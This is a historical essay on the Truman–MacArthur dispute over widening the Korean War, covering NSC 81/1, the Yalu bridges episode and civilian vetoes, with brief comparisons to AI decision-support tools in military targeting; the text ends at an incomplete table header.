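# Truman, MacArthur and civilian control of escalation when commanders use AI

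## What was the dispute between Truman and MacArthur, and why is it compared with AI-assisted command?

During the Korean War, President Harry S. Truman and General Douglas MacArthur, his commander in the Far East, disagreed over how far to carry the war. The dispute ended on 11 April 1951, when Truman removed MacArthur from all his commands. Americans have since treated it as the standard case of an elected leader overruling a general who wanted a wider war. It is relevant to AI-assisted command because overruling a general takes time, and armed forces are now giving commanders software that helps them find and strike targets faster.

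### Korea, the invasion and the UN mandate

Japan had ruled Korea since 1910. On the night of 10 August 1945, with Japan close to surrender, an American staff colonel, Charles Bonesteel, had thirty minutes to dictate a paragraph setting out which Allied army would disarm the Japanese in which territory. According to *Policy and Direction* (Schnabel, 1972), the US Army's official history of the Korean War's first year, Bonesteel wanted a line as far north as the Soviet Union would accept. He chose the 38th parallel, which cut Korea roughly in half and left Seoul, the capital, on the American side. Stalin did not object. The surrender line later became the border between two hostile states, a Soviet-backed one in the north and the US-backed Republic of Korea in the south.

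The United States had no plan to defend South Korea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, thought Korea had little strategic value, and the last American combat units left in 1949. North Korea invaded on 25 June 1950 and took Seoul within three days.

On 27 June 1950, the UN Security Council recommended that members help South Korea to "repel the armed attack and to restore international peace and security in the area" (printed with Resolution 84, 1950). The Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council and so did not veto the recommendation. Repelling the attack meant little more than a return to the 38th parallel, but some American officials soon argued that the looser aim of restoring peace and security allowed an invasion of the North. On 7 July, Resolution 84 put the contributing forces under a unified command led by the United States and asked Washington to name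 the commander. Truman named MacArthur the next day (Truman Library, 1950).

MacArthur already held three posts. He governed occupied Japan as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, led American forces in the region as Commander in Chief, Far East, and headed the US Army there. The UN Command was his fourth, and on 14 July South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, put his country's forces under MacArthur's command too. Truman's dismissal order, quoted in Korean War Online's *The Relief of MacArthur*, listed all four titles.

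### From the President to Tokyo

Orders went from the President through the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs to MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo. The Secretary was Louis Johnson until September 1950 and then George Marshall. General Omar Bradley chaired the Joint Chiefs, who used the Army Chief of Staff, General J. Lawton Collins, as their agent for Korea. The United Nations let MacArthur's command use its flag and received reports, but gave no orders. MacArthur testified in 1951 that his connection with the United Nations was "largely nominal."

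In July 1950 the Joint Chiefs opposed a plan for a UN committee that would have dealt with the commander directly, as Schnabel and Watson (1998) recount in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*. One reason, according to *A New Confidence*, a chapter of Schnabel's history reproduced by Korean War Online, was that they did not want the officer in the field to make, or even influence, decisions with political content. The country's most senior officers therefore already held the view that people now tend to credit to Truman alone. In 1951 they sent MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway, a directive stating that the instructions it listed were his authority for military operations in Korea (State Department Office of the Historian, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Commander in Chief*).

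Advice went up through the same chain. Staff officers drafted a position, the Joint Chiefs agreed on a memorandum, and the Secretary of Defense settled the political questions with the State Department. The paper then went to the National Security Council or straight to the President. Two episodes from the first week of the war show what happened when there was no time for this procedure.

The first concerns ground troops. MacArthur visited the front on 29 June and concluded that only American infantry could save South Korea. By Schnabel and Watson's reckoning, he then waited almost twelve hours before sending his request, which reached the Pentagon shortly after midnight, Washington time. Some hours later Collins, the Army Chief of Staff, questioned him by teletype and told him that he could not approve the request himself. Collins phoned the Secretary of the Army, who phoned the White House,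 and within an hour MacArthur had Truman's permission to move one reinforced regiment into the battle area. Washington took about five hours to respond, much less time than MacArthur had taken to send the request.

In the other episode, MacArthur did not wait for permission. While flying to Korea that same day, 29 June, he radioed an order to bomb North Korean airfields, although his instructions then allowed air attacks only south of the parallel. Korean War Online's *The Communist Challenge*, another chapter of Schnabel's history, dates the order to 24 hours before the Joint Chiefs gave permission. Truman approved such attacks anyway, so no quarrel followed, but he had no chance to refuse before MacArthur gave the order.

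Schnabel describes Washington's control over the war as unusually close, though he concedes that distance hampered communication. His description fits the early weeks better than the autumn. Collins later testified that in October 1950 MacArthur changed a plan the Joint Chiefs had approved and did not clear the changes with them, though doing so would have been simple.

### The terms of the argument

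Truman's government generally followed a policy of containment, which meant stopping communist states from expanding without trying to overthrow them. Defending South Korea up to the 38th parallel fit that policy. The advance into North Korea in October 1950 was rollback, which means taking territory back from communist rule, even if officials called it something else.

In a limited war, governments restrict the aims, the area or the weapons to keep the fighting from growing. When Truman allowed air attacks on North Korea, for example, the orders required pilots to stay well clear of the Manchurian and Soviet frontiers. Escalation is an increase in a war's area, targets, weapons or participants, and it can happen without disobedience. In one week the United States went from protecting the evacuation of American civilians to air and naval attacks south of the 38th parallel, then to attacks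 north of it, then to ground combat, and Truman approved each step.

Civilian control is the rule that elected or appointed civilian leaders, rather than officers, decide whether, where and for what ends a country uses force. Truman explained the dismissal by saying that "military commanders must be governed by the policies and directives issued to them", as DocsTeach quotes in *Telegram from General Omar Bradley to General Douglas MacArthur*. Collins's telephone call on 30 June is a small example of this rule, because the Army's top general had to get the President's answer for his field commander.

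A civilian veto is narrower than civilian control. It is the power of those leaders to stop a particular military action before it happens. On the morning of 30 June, for example, Truman turned down an offer of 33,000 troops from the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan. Leaders also exercise civilian control when they dismiss a general, but dismissal cannot undo an attack he has already made. A veto requires time for review, which is the interval between leaders learning of an intended action and the last moment when anyone can stop it. For the attack on the airfields on 29 June, that interval was effectively zero.

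### Two disputes, often told as one

The popular version of the dispute combines two arguments that were months apart and had different sides. In that version, MacArthur drags the country into North Korea, provokes China, and loses his job for it.

In the autumn of 1950, Truman's government and MacArthur largely agreed on trying to conquer North Korea. Truman approved a policy paper, NSC 81/1, that allowed operations north of the 38th parallel under certain conditions, and the UN General Assembly gave its backing in October. The limited friction between Truman's government and MacArthur was over how close to the Chinese border he should go, and with which troops.

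After China entered the war in strength at the end of November, the argument shifted to whether the United States should extend the fighting to China itself. MacArthur wanted to bomb and blockade China and to use Nationalist troops. Truman refused, and the Joint Chiefs backed him. Truman dismissed MacArthur for taking the disagreement to the public, not for disobeying a combat order. In the Senate hearings that followed, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief, said that a campaign over Manchuria would dissipate an air force that was barely adequate for its existing missions.

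The Korean War included two episodes that should be kept separate when drawing lessons about vetoes. In the autumn, civilian leaders approved the advance into North Korea, and the difficulty was withdrawing or narrowing that permission as signs of Chinese intervention grew. In the winter and spring, they refused to widen the war, and the refusal held. MacArthur's dismissal was part of this later dispute, although the worst military consequences came from the autumn advance.

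### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June 1950 | North Korea invades South Korea. |
| 30 June 1950 | Truman commits American ground troops. |
| 7–8 July 1950 | The Security Council recommends a unified command under the United States; Truman appoints MacArthur to lead it. |
| 15 September 1950 | MacArthur's forces land at Inchon, behind the North Korean front. |
| 27 September 1950 | The Joint Chiefs authorise MacArthur to operate north of the 38th parallel, under conditions. |
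| 7–9 October 1950 | The UN General Assembly endorses action towards a unified Korea; the US Eighth Army attacks across the parallel. |
| 15 October 1950 | Truman and MacArthur meet on Wake Island. |
| Late October 1950 | Chinese troops attack UN forces for the first time. |
| 24–25 November 1950 | MacArthur opens an offensive towards the Chinese border; Chinese armies strike back in force. |
| 24 March 1951 | MacArthur publicly threatens China with a wider war and offers to meet its commander. |
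| 11 April 1951 | Truman relieves MacArthur; Ridgway succeeds him. |

### Software that advises and weapons that select targets

The term "AI" tends to cover two kinds of military technology, which raise different problems for a president. A decision-support system gathers data, proposes targets or compares plans, while a person formally decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, which American commands use to manage intelligence and targets. An autonomous weapon system carries out part of the attack itself. The US Defense Department defines it as a system "that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari, 2026).

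Autonomous weapons in this sense predate the current wave of AI. Sari gives the example of the Phalanx, a shipboard gun that entered service in 1980. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and often under human supervision. The ICRC also warns that these limits are loosening.

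The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target through checking, approval and attack to assessing the result. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) finds that autonomous weapons act only in the phase where forces carry out the mission, whereas decision-support systems work across much more of the cycle. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) divides decision support into software that processes intelligence and software that nominates or recommends targets. It also describes a borderline case, in which a weapon with little autonomy of its own may rely on AI for the last stretch of its flight, or after it loses contact with its operator.

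Decision-support software is more relevant to a comparison with MacArthur than a weapon like the Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles but does not choose a new theatre of war. MacArthur's staff found targets and drew up plans for him to choose from. Decision-support software does some of that work, and the commander still chooses. The ICRC likewise insists that the people using such a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law and answer for the attack.

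If AI tools shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, leaders may have too little time to stop a commander from widening a war. A president would still have the legal authority to forbid a strike, but would have to learn of it and respond sooner, or decide in advance. How much sooner depends on which steps the software speeds up and whether the people reviewing the commander's plans also get faster. With only an aircraft radio, MacArthur left Washington no time to object to the airfield raids, so this problem predates AI. AI might change how often the problem arises and how many targets it involves at once.

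## Who decided to carry the war into North Korea?

Truman and his advisers in Washington made the decision. The advisers worked out the policy between July and early September 1950, and Truman approved it on 11 September, four days before MacArthur's forces landed at Inchon. MacArthur also wanted to carry the war north and had told two of the Joint Chiefs so in July, but he had more influence on how the army went north than on whether it went.

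The government had begun with a smaller aim. Schnabel and Watson record that on 29 June Truman told the National Security Council that American operations should restore peace in Korea and "restore the border". On 13 July a reporter asked whether the fighting would go beyond the 38th parallel. Truman answered that he would decide when it became necessary, a reply printed with a cable from his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson (1950). Within days, while American troops were still retreating, he asked the council what the United States should do once the North Koreans were back behind the parallel.

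### The argument in the State Department

The case for crossing into North Korea came largely from the officials who handled Korea and Japan. *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea* (Allison and Emmerson, 1950), a memorandum of 21 August, called the war "the first opportunity to regain territory from the Soviet bloc". Allison and Emmerson argued that a unified Korea would show the Japanese that Soviet expansion had a limit, would loosen Moscow's hold on Manchuria, and might drive a wedge between the Soviet Union and China. The Koreans wanted unification, and the UN General Assembly had endorsed it three times, though it had never endorsed using military force to achieve it.

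John Allison and John Emmerson thought that any attempt to unify Korea, even through the United Nations, would probably bring in Soviet or Chinese troops, and that the United States lacked the military strength to meet its aims. They hoped that Moscow might not be ready for a general war, especially if a large UN majority backed the plan. They recommended a UN programme for unification but did not explicitly recommend an invasion.

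Dean Rusk, the Assistant Secretary for Far Eastern Affairs, attended the meeting on 25 August where officials settled the State Department's position. The minutes, *United States Courses of Action in Korea* (Barco, 1950), record the group's conclusions but not who argued for them. The group concluded that UN forces should not stop at the parallel if China and the Soviet Union stayed out. It wanted no limit on destroying the North Korean army, but it did want "to put brakes on full military occupation of North Korea by US troops". It also wanted South Koreans to do most of the pursuing, with safeguards against a "blood bath". The group agreed to ask the Defense Department about giving MacArthur a deputy.

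The State Department's *Draft Position Paper for Meeting of Foreign Ministers in September* turned this into a formula for the allies. The commander could operate "without regard to the 38th parallel" as long as ground troops kept well away from the Manchurian and Soviet frontiers. The United Nations would decide how far the advance went.

George Kennan (1950), the diplomat most closely associated with containment, took the opposite view. Writing to Acheson in the same week as Allison and Emmerson, he supported the decision to defend South Korea but saw no need for an anti-Soviet government over the whole peninsula. He argued that the United States could not permanently keep Korea out of the Soviet orbit, and that a period of Russian influence there was better than continued American involvement. He proposed an understanding with Moscow in which the United States would accept a neutral, demilitarised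 Japan, and in return the North Koreans would withdraw and Asian troops under the UN would control Korea for a year or two. He also warned that MacArthur had "wide and relatively uncontrolled latitude", so Washington did not fully control what he said and did in its name.

Historians usually place Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, on the same side. The papers from his staff raise a narrower objection. One proposed settling the war before the UN offensive began. The department found much to recommend in the idea but put it "on ice" in early September, partly because an approach outside the Security Council seemed premature. Robert Hooker's *Suggested Political Actions To Be Taken in the Event U.N. Troops Move* (1950) called it "imprudent if not genuinely provocative" to cross into North Korea without giving Moscow and Peking substantial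 assurances. Hooker suggested a neutral Korea, a UN force there without Americans, and a guarantee against future Japanese aggression. Someone wrote on his draft that the staff had not considered it, so it is much better evidence of Hooker's opinion than of Nitze's.

Kennan had little chance of winning. He was about to leave the department, and he admitted to Acheson that American public opinion was not ready for such a policy. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) attributes his defeat to military realities and growing political pressure at home. His proposal also tied the question of the parallel to the future of Japan, so an official who only wanted to halt at the old border would have found it hard to use.

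### NSC 81/1, clause by clause

The National Security Council's staff drew on the State Department's drafts to write NSC 81, *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea*, which the council's executive secretary circulated on 1 September (Lay, 1950). One paragraph, on Soviet police and propaganda methods in the North, came word for word from Allison and Emmerson. The council discussed the draft on 7 September, and Truman approved a revised version, NSC 81/1, on 11 September.

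The final version permitted the commander to conduct operations north of the parallel, including landings and ground operations "in pursuance of a roll-back", to destroy the North Korean forces. CFR Education's *Korean War in 1950 (UNSC)* quotes this clause. The drafters may have used "roll-back" in the plain sense of pushing an army back. They thought the Security Council's June resolutions already covered defeating that army, but that unifying Korea by force was a further step that needed UN approval.

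The permission held only if, at the time of the operation, no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered North Korea, neither government had announced that it would send any, and neither had threatened to resist. According to the analysis in Lay, it was "possible, but not probable" that both powers would do nothing before UN troops reached the parallel, and if that did happen, Moscow had probably decided not to intervene. The weak point of the policy was that it treated inaction up to the parallel as a sign of consent, when China might need longer to decide or to move its troops.

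The draft kept UN operations out of "areas close to" the Manchurian and Soviet borders. It also said that "in no circumstances" should any but South Korean troops be used there. As Schnabel and Watson show, NSC 81/1 prohibited only crossing the borders. It said that "it should be the policy" not to use troops other than South Koreans near them.

Schnabel and Watson tentatively attribute this loosening to the Joint Chiefs. The Chiefs had told the Secretary of Defense on 7 September that the whole paper needed rewriting, because they believed it assumed the front would settle along the parallel. Acheson denied that it did. The Chiefs had consulted MacArthur and agreed with him that the first objective was to destroy the North Korean army. But they expected to do most of that in the south, leaving South Korean troops to mop up guerrillas in the north. If that forecast held, the exact wording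 about Americans near the Yalu River, the border with Manchuria, would hardly matter.

Acheson also got a change, in the opposite direction. The revised paper made clear that UN troops needed the President's approval before crossing the parallel. The draft had already required the President's explicit approval for any occupation of the North.

Under the draft, if major Soviet units openly joined the fighting, the commander was to defend his forces, avoid aggravating the situation and report to Washington. The draft allowed a stronger response to China. If major Chinese units fought south of the parallel, he was to keep fighting as long as he had a reasonable chance of success, and Washington should authorise air and naval action against China itself. The draft gave no equally clear instruction for what actually happened, which was that large Chinese forces attacked UN troops already in the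 North. The closest instruction was in a paragraph about Soviet or Chinese troops occupying the North, under which any UN forces already across the parallel were to prepare to withdraw and await orders.

### The directive of 27 September

The Joint Chiefs turned the policy into orders. They sent MacArthur a summary on 15 September, and he asked for the full paper, which an officer carried back to Tokyo. The formal directive took longer, partly because Truman was replacing his Secretary of Defense with George Marshall, who received the draft on 25 September. The State Department added a paragraph leaving the political future of the North to the United Nations, Truman approved the text, and the Chiefs sent it on 27 September.

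By then the army's rapid advance was putting pressure on the decision. According to Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, General Charles Bolte, the Army's operations chief, feared that the North Koreans would retreat intact if troops had to stop at the parallel because they had no orders. He called the authority to cross "a matter of military urgency" on the same day it was sent.

The directive gave MacArthur the objective of destroying the North Korean armed forces. Its limits were of unequal strength.

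| Subject | Instruction of 27 September | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing into Manchuria or the Soviet Union | "Under no circumstances" | Firm order |
| Air or naval action against either territory | Excluded | Firm order |
| Plans for operations and occupation in the North | Submit to the Joint Chiefs for approval | Firm order |
| Major Soviet units openly fighting in the North | Go on the defensive and report | Firm order, once he judged the units "major" |
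| Non-Korean ground troops near the northern borders | None, "as a matter of policy" | Stated policy |
| Operating north of the parallel at all | Only without major Soviet or Chinese entry, an announcement of it, or a military threat | His judgement of the enemy |
| Major Chinese units fighting in the South | Continue while resistance has a reasonable chance | His judgement of the enemy |
| Major Chinese units attacking in the North after the crossing | No specific instruction | Open |

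The Chiefs were stricter about China than the council's staff had been. They dropped the idea of air and naval action against it and ruled out attacks on Manchuria.

The same sentence used "under no circumstances" for one rule and "as a matter of policy" for the other, so a careful reader could see that the second rule was meant to be weaker. At first MacArthur did more than the weaker rule required. In the plan he sent on 28 September, only South Korean troops would go beyond a line across the narrow waist of the peninsula, well short of the Yalu. But the wording left him room to argue that he could set the rule aside for military reasons, and he set it aside in his order of 24 October.

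The conditions about Chinese entry were also weak because they relied on MacArthur's own reporting. The Chiefs told him to make special efforts to detect a Soviet or Chinese threat and to report it urgently, so he was expected to supply the information on which his permission depended. His intelligence chief had estimated on 31 August that China had about 246,000 regular troops in Manchuria, with 80,000 men reported near Antung, just across the Yalu. MacArthur still favoured crossing the 38th parallel, Korean War Online notes, and on 28 September he reported no sign of "present entry" by major forces. Even if that was accurate, it was little guide to the following month. In October the Chinese foreign ministry declared that the Chinese people "cannot stand idly by", as quoted by Korean War Online. Taken literally, the directive made such a threat a reason to halt further operations, but it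 did not specify who would decide whether a public warning counted.

### Why Washington wanted no announcement

Acheson had tried since July to keep officials quiet about the 38th parallel. In his cable of 14 July, he called it an "important and explosive question" and worried that Koreans would take any remark as a commitment. Within a week, a news agency quoted an unnamed American official in Korea who thought it unrealistic to halt at the parallel. Acheson (1950), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea*, demanded an explanation and asked what the embassy was doing to prevent this from happening again.

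At that stage the government had not made up its mind. By late September it had, but it kept silent to avoid a UN vote on crossing the 38th parallel. Reports reached Washington that the US Eighth Army would halt South Korean divisions at the parallel to regroup, apparently to wait for permission. On 29 September Marshall told MacArthur in a personal message to "feel unhampered tactically and strategically to proceed north of 38th parallel". Marshall explained that UN members would rather find that MacArthur had thought the crossing militarily necessary than have to vote on it.

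In context, Marshall's message was about the parallel. It did not mention the Yalu or withdraw any of the limits that the Chiefs had sent two days earlier. But "strategically" was a broad word to use with a confident general, and MacArthur claimed even more in his answer. He said that until the enemy surrendered, he regarded "all of Korea open for our military operations", and he proposed to publish a directive to that effect. The Joint Chiefs told him that publishing it would be unwise and that he should "let action determine the matter". Their reply, as Schnabel and Watson quote it, did not dispute his claim.

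The silence spared allied governments an awkward vote, and it let Washington present a political choice as a tactical one. It also meant nobody publicly explained where the advance would stop. Hooker had wanted to tell Moscow and Peking as much as possible at the moment of crossing. Washington told them very little, and its limits on American troops near the border could not reassure a Chinese government that did not know about them.

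### The resolution of 7 October

Truman had said on 21 September that he would let the United Nations decide whether troops should cross into North Korea. By the time the General Assembly voted, he had already approved MacArthur's campaign plan, and South Korean divisions were well inside the North.

The Soviet delegate had returned to the Security Council in August and could veto any resolution there, so the United States took the matter to the General Assembly. American diplomats helped draft a resolution that Britain introduced, and the Assembly adopted it by 47 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions. It recommended "all appropriate steps" to ensure "conditions of stability throughout Korea", elections under UN auspices, and a unified government. It also recommended that UN forces stay only as long as these aims required, but did not state whether they could impose the aims if the North Korean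 government refused to cooperate. India and Yugoslavia objected that the resolution went beyond repelling the invasion.

The Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to treat the resolution as general guidance, not a directive, though they added that it supported operations in the North. He later said his mission was "to clear out all North Korea, to unify it and to liberalize it". Acheson, however, testified in 1951 that force was for rounding up the army that had started the war, and that elections would unify the country. He later complained that MacArthur had read the resolution in a way its supporters would not have accepted. Schnabel and Watson are less severe, and rightly so, because a resolution calling for a single government throughout Korea, adopted while an army was marching north, was easy to read as MacArthur did.

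The one late suggestion of a pause came on 5 October, when the British Chiefs of Staff proposed that all forces except the South Koreans wait at the parallel for a week or two while the UN Command warned the North to surrender. Bradley replied that "this is just about what we are doing", since MacArthur had broadcast a surrender demand on 1 October and no American troops had yet crossed. American patrols crossed on 7 and 8 October, and the main attack followed on the 9th.

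### MacArthur's pressure, and the effect of Inchon

One can reasonably argue that MacArthur drove the decision. In mid-July, before Washington had a policy, he told Collins and Vandenberg that he meant to destroy the North Korean army and might need to occupy all of the North. In August Collins and the Navy chief, Admiral Forrest Sherman, agreed with him that he should have authority to cross the 38th parallel. The Joint Chiefs then cited his views when they criticized the draft of NSC 81. He also had his staff planning the new offensive on 26 September, a day before Washington's directive arrived.

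Still, the State Department reached much the same position independently and for its own reasons. Allison and Emmerson were thinking about Japan, Manchuria and the Soviet bloc. Acheson said that nobody could expect troops "to march up to a surveyor's line and stop". Truman had asked for a policy in July, approved one in September, and publicly told the Koreans on 1 September that they had a right to be united. MacArthur's agreement made the decision easier, but it is hard to find a point at which he forced it.

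Truman approved NSC 81/1 before Inchon, while the North Koreans still held most of South Korea. The rival view, that civilians chose the advance in the excitement after Inchon, therefore has the dates slightly wrong. But NSC 81/1 gave only conditional permission to advance into North Korea and stated that final decisions were not yet possible. The victory at Inchon made that permission usable. Among the historians whose views CFR Education summarises, Warren Cohen thinks the government gave in to a victor's temptation to expand its war aims. William Stueck stresses momentum, arguing that a delay would have thrown away a military advantage and disappointed voters during a congressional election campaign. These explanations are broadly compatible, because the victory made crossing into the North seem low-risk and halting seem timid.

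The Joint Chiefs became less willing to question MacArthur after the Inchon landing, which succeeded brilliantly despite their doubts. They had sent him three messages about it between 28 August and 7 September, and approved it in outline on 8 September. MacArthur sent the detailed orders with a courier, Lieutenant Colonel Lynn Smith, and told him, perhaps only half in jest, "Don't get there too soon." Smith began briefing the Chiefs at 11 a.m. on 14 September, six and a half hours before the assault. Because MacArthur had left them so little time for review, they could no longer have cancelled the landing by the time Smith had answered their questions.

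Two weeks later MacArthur sent the Chiefs a plan with obvious problems. He proposed to take X Corps, which had landed at Inchon, out of the line and ship it around the peninsula to Wonsan on the east coast. This removed two divisions from the pursuit and clogged the ports that supplied the Eighth Army. The two forces would have no common commander nearer than Tokyo, some 700 miles away. Several of MacArthur's own senior staff had favoured putting X Corps under the Eighth Army. Collins was sceptical too, but recalled that he and his colleagues were "perhaps somewhat overawed" by Inchon. The Chiefs approved the plan on 29 September, the day after MacArthur sent it. South Korean troops took Wonsan overland on 11 October, before the Marines could land there.

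The Chiefs insisted that the plan be approved at the highest level, so Marshall cleared it with Truman and Acheson. Truman therefore had two chances to hold the army at the parallel, but he approved first the directive and then the plan.

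## Why did Washington not stop the advance to the Chinese border?

Truman and his advisers had time to stop the advance, and the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of stopping on 8 November, sixteen days before MacArthur's last offensive began. But they had already given MacArthur permission to conquer North Korea, so stopping meant taking that permission back from a commander who had been winning and insisted that a halt would be a disaster. In the six weeks after 15 October, they questioned one of his orders but let it stand, stopped another but gave way the same day, and let the final offensive start while they were still discussing where it should end.

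### Wake Island

Truman announced on 10 October that he would meet MacArthur to discuss "the final phase" of UN action in Korea (Truman Library, 1950). They met on Wake Island, in the Pacific, on 15 October. Bradley (1950) compiled the visitors' notes in *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950*. The main conference lasted just over an hour and a half, and much of it was about rebuilding Korea, a peace treaty for Japan and the French war in Indochina. MacArthur expected formal resistance to end by Thanksgiving and hoped to have the Eighth Army back in Japan by Christmas.

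Truman asked about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference, and MacArthur answered, "Very little." He said China had 300,000 men in Manchuria but could get only 50,000 to 60,000 across the Yalu, and that without an air force the Chinese would suffer "the greatest slaughter" if they tried to reach Pyongyang, the North Korean capital. Nobody followed this up, and the next question was about war criminals. According to *The Big Question*, a chapter of Roy Appleman's official U.S. Army history of the 1950 campaign, about 120,000 Chinese soldiers were by then across the river, crossing it or marching towards it.

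MacArthur later said his answer had been speculative, and that whether China would go to war was a political question. He had also assumed that American aircraft would retaliate against China's bases and supply lines, and that the Chinese knew this. He was right that judging another government's intentions was more Washington's job than his. Appleman notes that none of the officials present disagreed with him, and that Bradley then asked for one of MacArthur's divisions for Europe.

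Twelve days earlier, on 3 October, the Chinese foreign minister, Chou En-lai, had told the Indian ambassador that China would send troops if American or other UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The warning reached Washington through India, and Washington forwarded it to Tokyo. Rusk's *Addendum to Notes on Wake Conference October 14* (1950) records that he raised it with MacArthur after the main meeting. MacArthur did not fully understand why the Chinese had "gone out on such a limb" and thought they must now be embarrassed. His intelligence chief, Major General Charles Willoughby, had just classed such threats as probably "diplomatic blackmail". American troops had been across the parallel for about a week with no visible Chinese response, so the threat must have looked like a bluff.

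MacArthur also told the conference, "I am going to put South Korean troops up there," meaning the border, and said he would pull the other troops back south of a line running from just north of Pyongyang to Hamhung on the east coast. Nobody asked whether Americans would go beyond that line first. Two days later, on 17 October, he set a new objective line farther north, at one point within 40 miles of Manchuria, and let troops of any nationality, including Americans, advance to it. Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory*, another chapter of Schnabel's history, mentions no objection from Washington.

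### The order of 24 October

Pyongyang fell on 19 October. On 24 October, MacArthur ordered his two ground commanders, General Walton Walker of the Eighth Army and General Edward Almond of X Corps, to advance as fast as possible with all their forces. The line he had drawn a week earlier became only a first objective. He also lifted the last restriction on non-Korean troops, explaining that he had imposed it only because the enemy might surrender.

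The order conflicted with the directive of 27 September, which kept non-Korean ground troops away from the border "as a matter of policy". The Joint Chiefs learned of the order the day MacArthur issued it and replied at once that he "undoubtedly had sound reasons" but that they would like to know them, since his action was "a matter of some concern". They did not tell him to suspend the order while he explained it.

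MacArthur answered on 25 October that the South Koreans were too weak, and too short of good officers, to take the border area alone. He argued that the Chiefs had told him the directive was not final and might need changing as events developed, and that they had stated a policy about non-Korean troops without banning them. In his view, Marshall's message telling him to feel "unhampered" had modified the earlier instructions. He finished by saying that "this entire subject was covered in my conference at Wake Island".

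The last claim is doubtful. Korean War Online notes that nobody else at Wake recorded any mention of using non-Korean troops along the border, and that in Bradley's notes MacArthur promised to put South Koreans there. One could argue that if MacArthur meant to pull troops back, they must first have gone forward. He and Truman had also talked privately for more than an hour before the conference. Teaching American History's *Memorandum Regarding October 15 Meeting with MacArthur*, a short account of that talk from Truman's side, records MacArthur's assurance that the Chinese would not attack but does not mention troops at the border.

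The Chiefs let MacArthur's order stand. On 26 October, a reporter asked Truman whether UN forces would go all the way to Manchuria. Truman replied that, as he understood it, "the Korean divisions will occupy the Korean border" (Truman Library, 1950). Asked whether that excluded American troops, he said it did, along the whole northern frontier. He was publicly announcing a limit that MacArthur's order had removed, and his military advisers had known about the order for two days. Perhaps nobody had told Truman, or perhaps he was describing who would hold the frontier after the fighting.

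Chinese troops were already fighting in Korea when MacArthur defended his order on 25 October. That day, a South Korean division captured the first Chinese prisoner of the war. A South Korean regiment reached the Yalu on the 26th, but Chinese troops then cut it off and nearly destroyed it. Officials in Washington were still planning for peace. On the 25th, the Army proposed not sending most of the reservists who were due to sail as replacements, and the Chiefs were asking several allies not to send the battalions they had promised. MacArthur wrote to Truman on 30 October (*Message from Douglas MacArthur*, 1950), and George Elsey, a White House aide, suggested a reply congratulating him on progress that "continues to be most remarkable".

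### The Yalu bridges

On the night of 1 November a Chinese division inflicted heavy losses on an American regiment, the 8th Cavalry, near Unsan. Walker pulled the Eighth Army back behind the Chongchon River, and MacArthur had his chief of staff telephone to ask why the advance had stopped. On 3 November the Joint Chiefs asked MacArthur for his assessment. He replied the next day that full Chinese intervention was a "distinct possibility", but that there were "many fundamental logical reasons against it". He advised against hasty conclusions.

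On 5 November, MacArthur ordered a two-week air campaign across North Korea, with crews flying "to exhaustion if necessary" and targets including the Korean ends of all the bridges over the Yalu. According to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, MacArthur's headquarters mentioned the plan to bomb the most important bridges, at Sinuiju, in a routine teleconference with the Army staff on 6 November. If the news had gone up through normal channels, the bombers might have been well on their way before the country's leaders heard of it. But General George Stratemeyer, MacArthur's air commander, sent the Air Force a separate message describing his orders, which arrived about three and a half hours before take-off.

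Within minutes, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett learned of the plan to bomb the bridges. He doubted that destroying them was worth the risk of bombing Chinese territory, and went to see Acheson and Rusk. Rusk reminded them that the United States had promised to consult Britain before any action that might involve attacks on Manchuria, and that it was seeking a Security Council resolution calling on China to stop. He also worried about China's mutual-assistance treaty with the Soviet Union. Marshall thought the raid unwise unless a mass movement across the river threatened MacArthur's troops. Acheson then called Truman in Independence, Missouri. Truman would approve the bombing only if the troops faced an immediate and serious threat, and MacArthur had reported none.

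The Joint Chiefs therefore ordered MacArthur to postpone all bombing within five miles of the Manchurian border and to explain himself. A note to a later message from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) gives the time of this order as 11:47 a.m. The bombers were due to leave Japan an hour and twenty minutes later. Lovett, Acheson, Marshall, Truman and the Chiefs had taken about two hours and ten minutes to decide and send the order. This was a full civilian veto, but it was possible only because Stratemeyer had thought the plan worth a separate message.

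MacArthur obeyed, "under the gravest protest that I can make". He now reported that men and equipment were "pouring across all bridges" and threatened the "ultimate destruction" of his command. He wrote that every hour of delay would cost American and other UN lives. He asked that Truman himself be told of the restriction, apparently not realising that Truman had ordered it. Bradley read the message to Truman over the telephone. Truman still feared a stray attack on Manchuria, but he let the raid go ahead because MacArthur was on the scene and felt so strongly about it.

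The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the situation MacArthur now described was very different from the one in his last report. They authorised him to bomb Sinuiju and the Korean ends of the bridges if he still thought the raid essential to the safety of his forces when their message reached him. He was not to bomb dams or power plants on the river, and he was to take extreme care not to violate Manchurian territory or airspace. These conditions added little to his own order, which had already limited the attack to the Korean ends, spared the hydroelectric plants and forbidden border violations. The main change was that MacArthur now judged whether the danger was great enough, as Truman had done that morning.

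The raids on the Yalu bridges began on 8 November and achieved little. By Appleman's count, about 180,000 Chinese troops were already in Korea. Anti-aircraft guns in Manchuria forced the bombers above 20,000 feet, and the ban on crossing the border left them few lines of approach. They had cut four bridges by the end of the month, but by then the river had frozen over in many places and troops could cross on the ice. Bradley had told the National Security Council on 9 November that he did not believe the bombing would keep the Chinese out.

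### Counting the Chinese

The estimates rose through November, but never came close to the real figure.

| Date | Estimate at the time | Appleman's later count |
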